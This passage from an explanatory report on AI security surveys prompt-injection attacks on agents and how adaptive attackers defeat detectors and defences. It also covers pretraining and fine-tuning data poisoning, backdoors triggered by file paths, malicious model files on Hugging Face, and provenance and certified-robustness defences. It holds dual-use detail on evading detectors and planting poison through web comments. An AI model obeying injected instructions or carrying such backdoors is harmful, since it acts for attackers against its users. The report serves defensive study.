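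The to-do list makes the problem even harder because it is also an instruction inside an email, and the user wants the assistant to follow it. A model that ignored every instruction in her inbox would be safe from the attacker but couldn't do this task.

Experiments confirm that vague requests are riskier. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left open. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tools. A standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with no defence succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside content. It succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases for the two more precise kinds of request.

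### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses text written before the test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. The difference matters because a developer can block a known list of attacks without making the system much safer, and a real attacker who fails can try something else.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Using automated search, attackers trained by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 people, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence marks the untrusted text, and another repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

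The same pattern appears with attacks from real websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live pages between September 2025 and September 2026, and tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original injections succeeded on only 0.49–4.00% of tasks. When an injection failed, one language model analysed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. This raised the success rate to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five agents.

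Adaptive tests can overstate the everyday risk. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Many real attackers will give up sooner. But a defence that stops only those attackers is a poor reason to let an assistant read email from strangers and move money.

### Training the model to resist

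Developers build one defence into the model itself by training it on examples of injections until it learns to carry on with the user's task. In the email example, the model would read the attacker's instruction and perhaps mention it in the summary, but would not forward the inbox.

The best models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind, note that attacks from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker from eight teams of two AI agents, which shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. Each agent had 20 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, making 320 attempts per scenario.

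Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the test, withstood the whole campaign in 66 of 100 scenarios. That is a 34% failure rate, though with so few scenarios the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 44%. Three earlier Gemini models withstood between 1% and 10% of the campaigns, and three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each withstood 1%.

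Resistance depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. Gemini 4 Argon resisted practically every scenario for the first 150 attempts when Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, but 87% when the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. A resistance score therefore goes out of date when a better attacker appears, even if the defended model stays the same.

The success rate for a single attempt is also a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks: attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker making a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in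 others, so an operator should find out which situations are most vulnerable.

### Detecting hostile input

A detector examines material before the agent sees it and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. At the hospital, it would screen each email and might well catch a blunt order to forward the inbox, but it could also remove the to-do list, which also consists of instructions.

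A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. This supports using a separate detector, since an agent often fails to use its ability to recognise attacks while carrying out a task.

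False alarms are the main difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at the classification task, wrongly flagged 13.82–15.10% of harmless pages. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in their original HTML and up to 7.40% in other formats. If one page in 1,000 is hostile, even the 1.35% rate produces about 13 false alarms for every hostile page. The same problem arose in building the benchmark. A classifier or keyword search flagged about 1.09 million pages as suspicious, but a panel of three language models judged that only 5.3% of them contained a working injection.

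Adaptive attackers can also get past detectors. Ma and colleagues used a language model to diagnose why earlier injections had failed and write new ones. The model had six rounds per target and was given only the success rate of each version. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by the detector PIGuard, the injections' success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0%. It reached 54.2% on requests that left the action open, where an injection can pass for ordinary information instead of giving an order.

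*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested better-disguised attacks. These were ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that a session had expired, whose buttons led to a malicious download, a fake login page or a request for permissions. The harmful address appeared in the page's code but not on the screen. The tests combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful goals, and covered both agents that see only the screen and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

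Adaptive attacks succeeded in an average of 91.87% of runs against the screen-only agents, across ten defences, and 91.99% against the others, across eleven. Adaptation explains only part of this, because fixed pop-ups already succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs without a defence, and most defences barely reduced those rates. Three defences did better against fixed attacks. SnapGuard, a screenshot detector, held them to 24.3% against the screen-only agents and 15.9% against the others, but adaptive attacks raised those figures to 78.3% and 80.6%. With DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task, adaptation raised success from 60.9% to 88.3% against the screen-only agents and from 70.4% to 74.1% against the others. ICD, which gives the agent examples of cautious reasoning, helped only the screen-only agents, and adaptation raised success against them from 36.9% to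 69.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector on their own attack pages. It then stopped every fixed attack, but it flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screen-only agents and 76.7% for the others, up from 1.1%. It seems to have learned to treat pop-ups in general as suspicious.

### Filtering output in ordinary code

An output filter checks what the model produces before it reaches anyone. If the filter is ordinary code, such as a search for forbidden text, no wording can change the rule it applies.

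Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations in April. They put three secrets, such as a database access code, into a model's system prompt. An attacking model had ten attempts per round to extract them, for up to 500 rounds, and kept rewriting its most successful attempts. The protections that depended on the defending model all eventually failed, as did a screen on incoming messages. The screen lasted 39 rounds before a severe leak, and written rules against revealing credentials lasted 49. Security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest of these, at 277 rounds. Only the two configurations with an output filter never leaked, across 15,000 attacks by the paper's count.

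This result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the scoring both checked only whether a reply contained text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that if a model had spelled out a secret letter by letter, or encoded it, the filter would not have blocked the reply and the scoring would not have counted it as a leak.

The other protections combined also worked better than the headline result suggests. With every layer except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10. Each of the three secrets counted for 0.30, so none was revealed.

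The attacker in this experiment was the user, so the attack resembles a jailbreak more than a hostile email. An output filter would help the hospital if the attacker wanted a known password. It would help much less with the inbox, because the assistant has to quote emails to do its job and nobody can list in advance every sentence that must stay private. The filter could instead check the recipient and block mail to unknown addresses, but it would then be restricting the agent's actions rather than checking its text.

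### Limiting what the agent may do: Progent

Progent applies least privilege to each action an agent takes. A policy lists the permitted tool calls and arguments, and ordinary code blocks everything else. An attacker can still mislead the agent but cannot make it act outside the policy.

In the email example, the policy at first permits only a search for the to-do email. Once the list arrives, a language model proposes a wider policy that allows the assistant to read recent mail, look up the user's Slack name and post to Slack. Before the proposal takes effect, a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change is a narrowing when

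A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Policy changes that narrow permissions, such as restricting Slack posts to the user's own account, take effect automatically, but changes that expand permissions need approval. The attacker's email may fool the model that writes the policies into proposing permission to send email. The solver identifies this as an expansion, so the inbox's contents are not sent out unless someone approves the change.

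The approval step can still fail because the to-do list and the attacker's email both lead to requests for new permissions, and the person approving them has to tell which is which. Shi and colleagues found that such requests are rare, with only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needing approval. An operator can also set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, but this removes the guarantee that no attack can widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. Even then, most attacks may fail. Narisetty and colleagues note that when Progent's developers simulated a user who approved everything, their adaptive attacks succeeded only about 0.5–4.2% of the time.

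Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They ran eight user tasks three times in each of three simulated workplaces. Mean attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

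The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the fixed one. The researchers suspect that its polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three workplaces, attacks never succeeded even without Progent, which lowers every average. Without that workplace, the figures are about 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. Ma and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the attacker revised its injections six times. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time with no defence. That supports the main claim, though 7.7% would still be too high for an assistant that can make payments.

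*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent is also limited because it checks tool calls but not text. If the attacker wants a false sentence in the summary, such as a new phone number for the pharmacy, the assistant can post that summary to Slack without breaking any rule.

### Planning before reading: CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL separates the user's request from outside material, which a language model normally mixes together. One model sees the request but no outside material, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. Another model reads the outside material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check the data against security rules before every action.

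Suppose the user asks to have a summary of her recent emails sent to her on Slack. The planning model writes a program that fetches the emails, passes them to the reading model to summarise, and posts the summary to her Slack account. The attacker's email may distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that forwards the inbox, because the planning model finished the program before the reading model received the email.

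CaMeL works poorly for the original request, which was to do whatever tasks are on the to-do list. The planning model has no access to the list, so it cannot plan the work. The user has to state the tasks herself or approve actions that come from the email, which gives the attacker another chance to mislead her.

Connecting several protected agents can also make them vulnerable to hostile instructions again. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and told a messaging agent to send out a summary. A hostile instruction in the database passed into the summary as untrusted data, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

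The repair is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. The repair made only a small difference because few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the weakness it fixes, but an attacker who knew about the weakness would target it.

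### Why the success rates differ

The success rates range from zero to more than 95%, partly because the experiments measured different things.

| Study | Attacker's effort | Attacker's goal | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 64 attempts per task | A changed answer or a harmful action | An automatic check confirms the goal at least once |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Up to 320 attempts per scenario | A harmless action unrelated to the task | The right tool call, with nearly exact details, at least once |
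| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 10 rounds per page | A download, login or permission | The agent completes the step before any alarm, in repeat runs |
| Deep and colleagues | Up to 5,000 attempts per campaign | Secrets in the system prompt | Text from the prompt appears in a reply |
| Narisetty and colleagues | One handmade template | A harmful action | The agent carries out the action |

An attacker's effort matters most when one success in many attempts is enough. Chen and colleagues count an agent as having failed if one attack in 64 succeeds. This is a fair way to judge an assistant if the attacker can send 64 emails, but it is too harsh if the first failed attempt alerts someone. Their attacker could also study the agent's behaviour after each failed attempt, while someone who emails a hospital normally sees none of that behaviour.

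Attackers can change an AI system's answer more easily than they can make it take an action. Adaptive attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 40.57% of the goals that only required a different answer and 7.90% of those that required an action such as sending a message or altering a file. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. Judging from how the two rates combine, about 70% of the goals only required a different answer, so the overall success rates overstate the danger of harmful actions. A wrong answer can still hurt someone, for example if it concerns a drug dose.

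The swarm experiment deliberately used harmless goals. A model may refuse to forward an inbox because it recognises theft, not because it can tell whose instructions to follow. Logging a stranger's blood pressure raises no such suspicion, so it tests only the second ability. Kurakin and colleagues had also switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. With those defences on, a version of their attack using AgentDojo's openly malicious goals succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. In the main experiment, the attack had succeeded against the same model in 99 of 100 scenarios. The goals, the attacking model and the number of attempts also differed between the two tests, so the outside defences may not explain all of the improvement.

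### What the defences cost in usefulness

Ma and colleagues offer the best comparison of how much defences interfere with agents' normal work, because they ran ten defences on the same tasks without any attack. PIGuard and another detector, ProtectAI, reduced agents' task completion rate by a quarter to a half because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. Progent reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL gave the strongest protection overall but caused the largest reduction on four of the five models.

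The stricter designs have smaller drawbacks with more capable models. Narisetty and colleagues cite a result in which CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, which are probably worse at writing a complete plan in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the drawbacks of their repaired version tended to shrink as models became more capable.

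Progent also performs worse when a weak model writes its policies. In the test with Qwen2.5-7B, which both wrote the policies and did the tasks, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The policies may have forbidden steps that the tasks required.

An operator can avoid some of these drawbacks by giving the agent less to decide. If an assistant only summarises mail, the operator can remove its permission to send any without making the assistant less useful. If the user reads her to-do list and types the tasks into her request, CaMeL can plan them and the attacker's email cannot add another. This takes her a minute, but an assistant that needs it for every task saves her less work than one that reads the list itself.

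## Manipulation through training data and supplied components

An attacker can also manipulate an AI system before deployment, by tampering with the data and components used to build it. Few organisations build a system entirely themselves. The hospital would probably download an open-weight language model, fine-tune it (train it further) on its own dosing records, and run it with software packages written by developers it does not know.

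An attacker can exploit each of these. He can poison the data, either by slipping false records into the hospital's collection or by publishing web pages that the original developer will gather for training. He can publish a model that contains a backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Or he can hide a malicious program in a model's file or in a package that loads it. Poisoned data and backdoored models change how the AI behaves, while a malicious program attacks the computer it runs on. A virus scanner may recognise the malicious program, but it won't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, which are just numbers.

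### How a backdoor differs from an ordinary error

A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in a model. It appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a patient's record, and the model otherwise works normally. Ordinary errors, by contrast, come from something the model learned badly, and they turn up in realistic tests about as often as in use.

Accuracy tests miss backdoors because testers use inputs that resemble everyday ones, which almost never contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs by chance in one record in 10 million. A test on 10,000 records has a 0.1% chance of including it, but an attacker can write the phrase into a record whenever they want the system to fail.

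Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested models that they had poisoned themselves. On standard tests of general ability, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, much of it from the public web.

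Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained each version three times, producing 72 models.

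The planted behaviour was harmless: after the trigger, the model should produce gibberish. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) )

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so it is low for sensible text and high for gibberish. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

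They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that small numbers of poisoned examples, often under 1% of the data, also determined the outcome in other fine-tuning studies.

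Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not establish whether backdooring more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

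### Why a fixed number matters

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so for a training set of D tokens that assumption requires

n = 0.001 × D / 1,680

documents.

| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
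| Documents needed for a fixed 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Documents needed for a fixed count | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the training set in 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The larger model's training set is slightly more than twenty times the size of the smaller one's, but the attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents for both. They total about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels, and the larger training set offers more places to plant them. If the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data instead, the attacker's work would grow with the training set, and large models would be safer because of their size. The leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 documents to them is an extrapolation.

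### What later experiments added

Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives post-training and whether it can make an agent take actions. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address.

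When the trigger was a company's name in an ordinary file path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent averaged only 10.5% over three training runs.

This shows that a backdoor can survive clean post-training, but it does not confirm that 250 documents are enough for behaviour this complicated. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison from 0.1% of the tokens to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in single runs with the rare string. These documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. An attacker probably needs far more poison to make an agent run their program than to make it produce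 nonsense.

Post-training removed much more of the poison's effect in another experiment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the largest model's preference for the chosen company by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. Larger models lost more of the effect, whereas in the experiment by Hu and colleagues they kept more of it. One possible reason is that ordinary conversations can correct a general preference because it has no trigger, whereas correcting a backdoor requires its trigger, which clean data rarely contains.

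The percentage does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned and clean models on ordinary text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the amount of poison stays fixed while the training set grows twentyfold, and C and a stay the same, the damage shrinks by a factor of 20ᵃ. General sabotage therefore gets harder as training sets grow, even if planting a simple backdoor does not.

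Adding clean data does not reliably fix poisoned fine-tuning data either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting the poisoned data can strengthen its effect. The experiments used small open-weight models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls, so it is unclear how often this would happen in practice.

### Whether outsiders can reach the training data

Much of the text in a leading developer's training set comes from public websites, and many of those let strangers add content. This means that an attacker doesn't need to work for the developer to place text in the set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

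Graf and colleagues estimated how easily poison could enter through comment sections. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies with their own text. Of these planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly published training set. The chance of success for a randomly chosen page is therefore

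0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. That is too many to do by hand, but Graf and colleagues consider it feasible with automated commenting.

The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about a thirtieth as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier experiment. Some websites block automated posting, and leading developers may collect and filter pages differently. The same analysis found that poison in online advertisements would not reach the training data, because the extracted text omits the advertisements' content.

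The sceptic is right that neither team carried out a complete attack on a commercial model. The hospital still has reason to worry, because its fine-tuning set is much smaller and may be easier for an attacker to reach. If it trains on messages from its patient portal, anyone with an account can add text to the training data.

### Malicious models on a public repository

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the repository as a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows computers, the script secretly downloaded a program that collected passwords,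 browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker.

The counterfeit reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two auto-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer does not give an upload date or a number of victims, so it is unclear how long the repository was online or how much damage it did.

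*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a smaller case from March. A fake version of Qwen2, an open-weight model, had been on Hugging Face for three days and had been downloaded 108 times when an investigator reported it. Anyone who loaded it could give the attacker remote control of their computer. None of the site's scanners flagged it, because the attacker used an old file format that they could not inspect. The file was also about 30,000 times too small for the model it was presented as, so a size check would have exposed it.

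Malicious files seem to be rare. A scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The scan checked only certain hiding places in one file format, so it would have missed other attacks, and one person may account for several downloads. Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but a copy of one was still available from another service, Ollama.

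### Controls on training data

A developer can begin by recording the source, collection date, and hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents, so it no longer matches if someone later swaps or edits the file. The records also let the developer remove everything from a source that turns out to be compromised. They do not stop poisoned content that was already on a page when the developer collected it. Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that the field has largely neglected the origins of data while working on audits and transparency about finished models.

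Filtering stops crude poison, such as spam or obvious nonsense. If a filter catches a share c of the poisoned documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, he must plant

n = 250 / (1 − c)

A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. This makes the attack harder, but a determined attacker may still succeed.

Current filters mostly screen for poor quality, not hostile intent. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. When they had a model rewrite the text before training, the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. They suggest that developers filter comments separately from a page's main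 text and treat a page as riskier if new comments appear between two visits by the crawler.

### Signatures, lists of components and file formats

To sign a model, the publisher calculates the file's hash h and uses a private key to turn it into a signature s. Anyone with the matching public key can then run the check

Verify(public key, h, s) = true or false

If an attacker changes even one weight, the hash changes and the check fails. Signing therefore exposes tampering between the publisher and the user. It also exposes a counterfeit, provided the user checks the file against the real publisher's key. Whoever made the fake Privacy Filter could not have signed it with OpenAI's private key but could have used their own, and software that accepts any valid signature would have accepted it.

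A familiar account name does not verify who supplied a model. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, warns that an attacker can re-register an abandoned account name and upload a different model at the old address. Automated systems that fetch models by name may then download the attacker's version.

A valid signature proves who published a model file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is sound. The check uses only the key, the hash and the signature, none of which describes how the model behaves. Suppose a reputable developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned documents that implant a backdoor, then signs it. Every hospital that downloads the model will find the signature valid, but its copy will contain the backdoor.

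A bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software packages in a system, with the supplier, version and hash of each. The hospital can compare these hashes with those that investigators publish to find known malicious components already in service, though the list does not block an attack by itself. KIberblick identified the copy on Ollama through such a comparison, because its hash matched one in Düzgün's analysis.

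Safe file formats stop malicious code from running when someone loads a model's weights. Some older formats can contain commands that the computer carries out during loading, and the fake Qwen2 exploited this. The newer safetensors format stores the weights as plain data. Düzgün explains that its loading software also rejects files with extra data at the end, so an attacker cannot hide a program there. Safe formats do not stop backdoors in the model itself, because these consist of ordinary weights.

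Malicious code can also arrive in other files. Some models come with their own Python code, and a setting called trust_remote_code controls whether the user's computer runs it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) calls running such untrusted code a critical security concern. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a campaign that abused the setting to install cryptocurrency miners from 31 repositories. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, but the security company Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000. Switching the setting off is sensible but has not always been enough. *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports a flaw in Hugging Face's widely used loading software that let a malicious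 model run code even with the setting off. Operators therefore also need to keep the loading software up to date.

### Testing a model for backdoors

A tester has to activate a backdoor in the weights to find it, usually without knowing the trigger. A trigger of ten lower-case letters could be any of about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) strings. Trying similar strings is unlikely to help, because they mostly failed to activate the backdoors in the models that Souly and colleagues tested.

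Testers have a better chance of finding a backdoor if its trigger occurs naturally. The largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained reacted to file paths that were not in the poisoned documents about as often as to those that were (92.0% and 92.2%). The hospital should therefore test an agent on a realistic copy of its own systems, with its own folder names and record formats, as well as on a standard benchmark. If the test reveals a backdoor, the hospital can reject the model before it reaches patients, but a clean result does not show that the model has no backdoor.

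Hu and colleagues therefore also recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, as Progent does. A rule against running downloaded programs would stop their backdoored agent even if nobody found the trigger, but it would not help if a backdoor only changed the dose the model recommends.

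## What can be proved about resistance to manipulation

An experiment can show that a defence fails, but when a defence passes, a better attacker might still defeat it. A mathematical proof could establish whether the defence would hold against attackers nobody has encountered yet. Such proofs exist for image classifiers, within narrow limits, but the best-known theorems for language models and agents concern what defenders cannot achieve.

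### Randomised smoothing

The insurer that judges operations from scans could protect itself with randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, has the model classify them all, and reports the most common answer. A dishonest clinic's changes are small compared with the noise, so they can shift only a limited share of the votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

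R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and pA and pB are the probabilities that the model gives the leading answer and the runner-up to a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

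Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model calls 90% of the noisy copies "healthy" and 10% "diseased". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

The proof considers the worst possible model that would still produce these vote shares. Against that model, a change of size d lowers the share for "healthy" to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. A change of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and the share reaches 50% only at 0.64. Nothing else about the model matters, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design.

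The insurer never sees the clinic's original scan, so it calculates R around the scan it receives. If the original lies within that distance, both versions get the same answer.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is small. An attacker limited to this radius could change a single colour value by 163 of the 255 steps that image files use, or change all of the roughly 150,000 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel image by less than half a step each. The ImageNet attacks described earlier could change every value by four steps, a total change of about 6.1, which is more than nine times the guaranteed radius.

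The guarantee does not cover a clinic that submits another patient's scan. It also means only that the model will give the same answer for the original and altered scans, so if the model misreads the original, it will misread the altered version too.

Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds. For everyday predictions they used far fewer copies and let the system abstain when the vote was close. An attacker can make the system abstain with a change slightly smaller than R that brings the vote close to even. The insurer would then have to send the scan to a radiologist, so the clinic could cause delays even if it could not change the answer.

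The noise also makes the model less accurate. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

| Guaranteed radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Another method removes the statistical uncertainty. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network whose outputs can never change by more than its input does, so a small change to an image cannot alter the answer when the top answer's score is far ahead of the rest. Their largest ImageNet model, with two billion parameters, classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and could guarantee a correct answer for 22.4% under any change within a radius of 1. Both figures are well below what smoothing achieved in 2019, so for now full certainty comes with much lower accuracy.

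A certificate is best read as a minimum, because a system may resist more attacks than its certificate covers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that measured resistance exceeded the guaranteed figure in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the measured figure left out traffic that the detector had misclassified before any attack. The tests also used fixed attacks built on a different model.

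These guarantees don't carry over easily to language. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that read both images and text, but its guarantee covers only the image. Distance is a poor measure for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and a hostile email is rarely a slightly altered version of a harmless one.

### Vassilev's theorem

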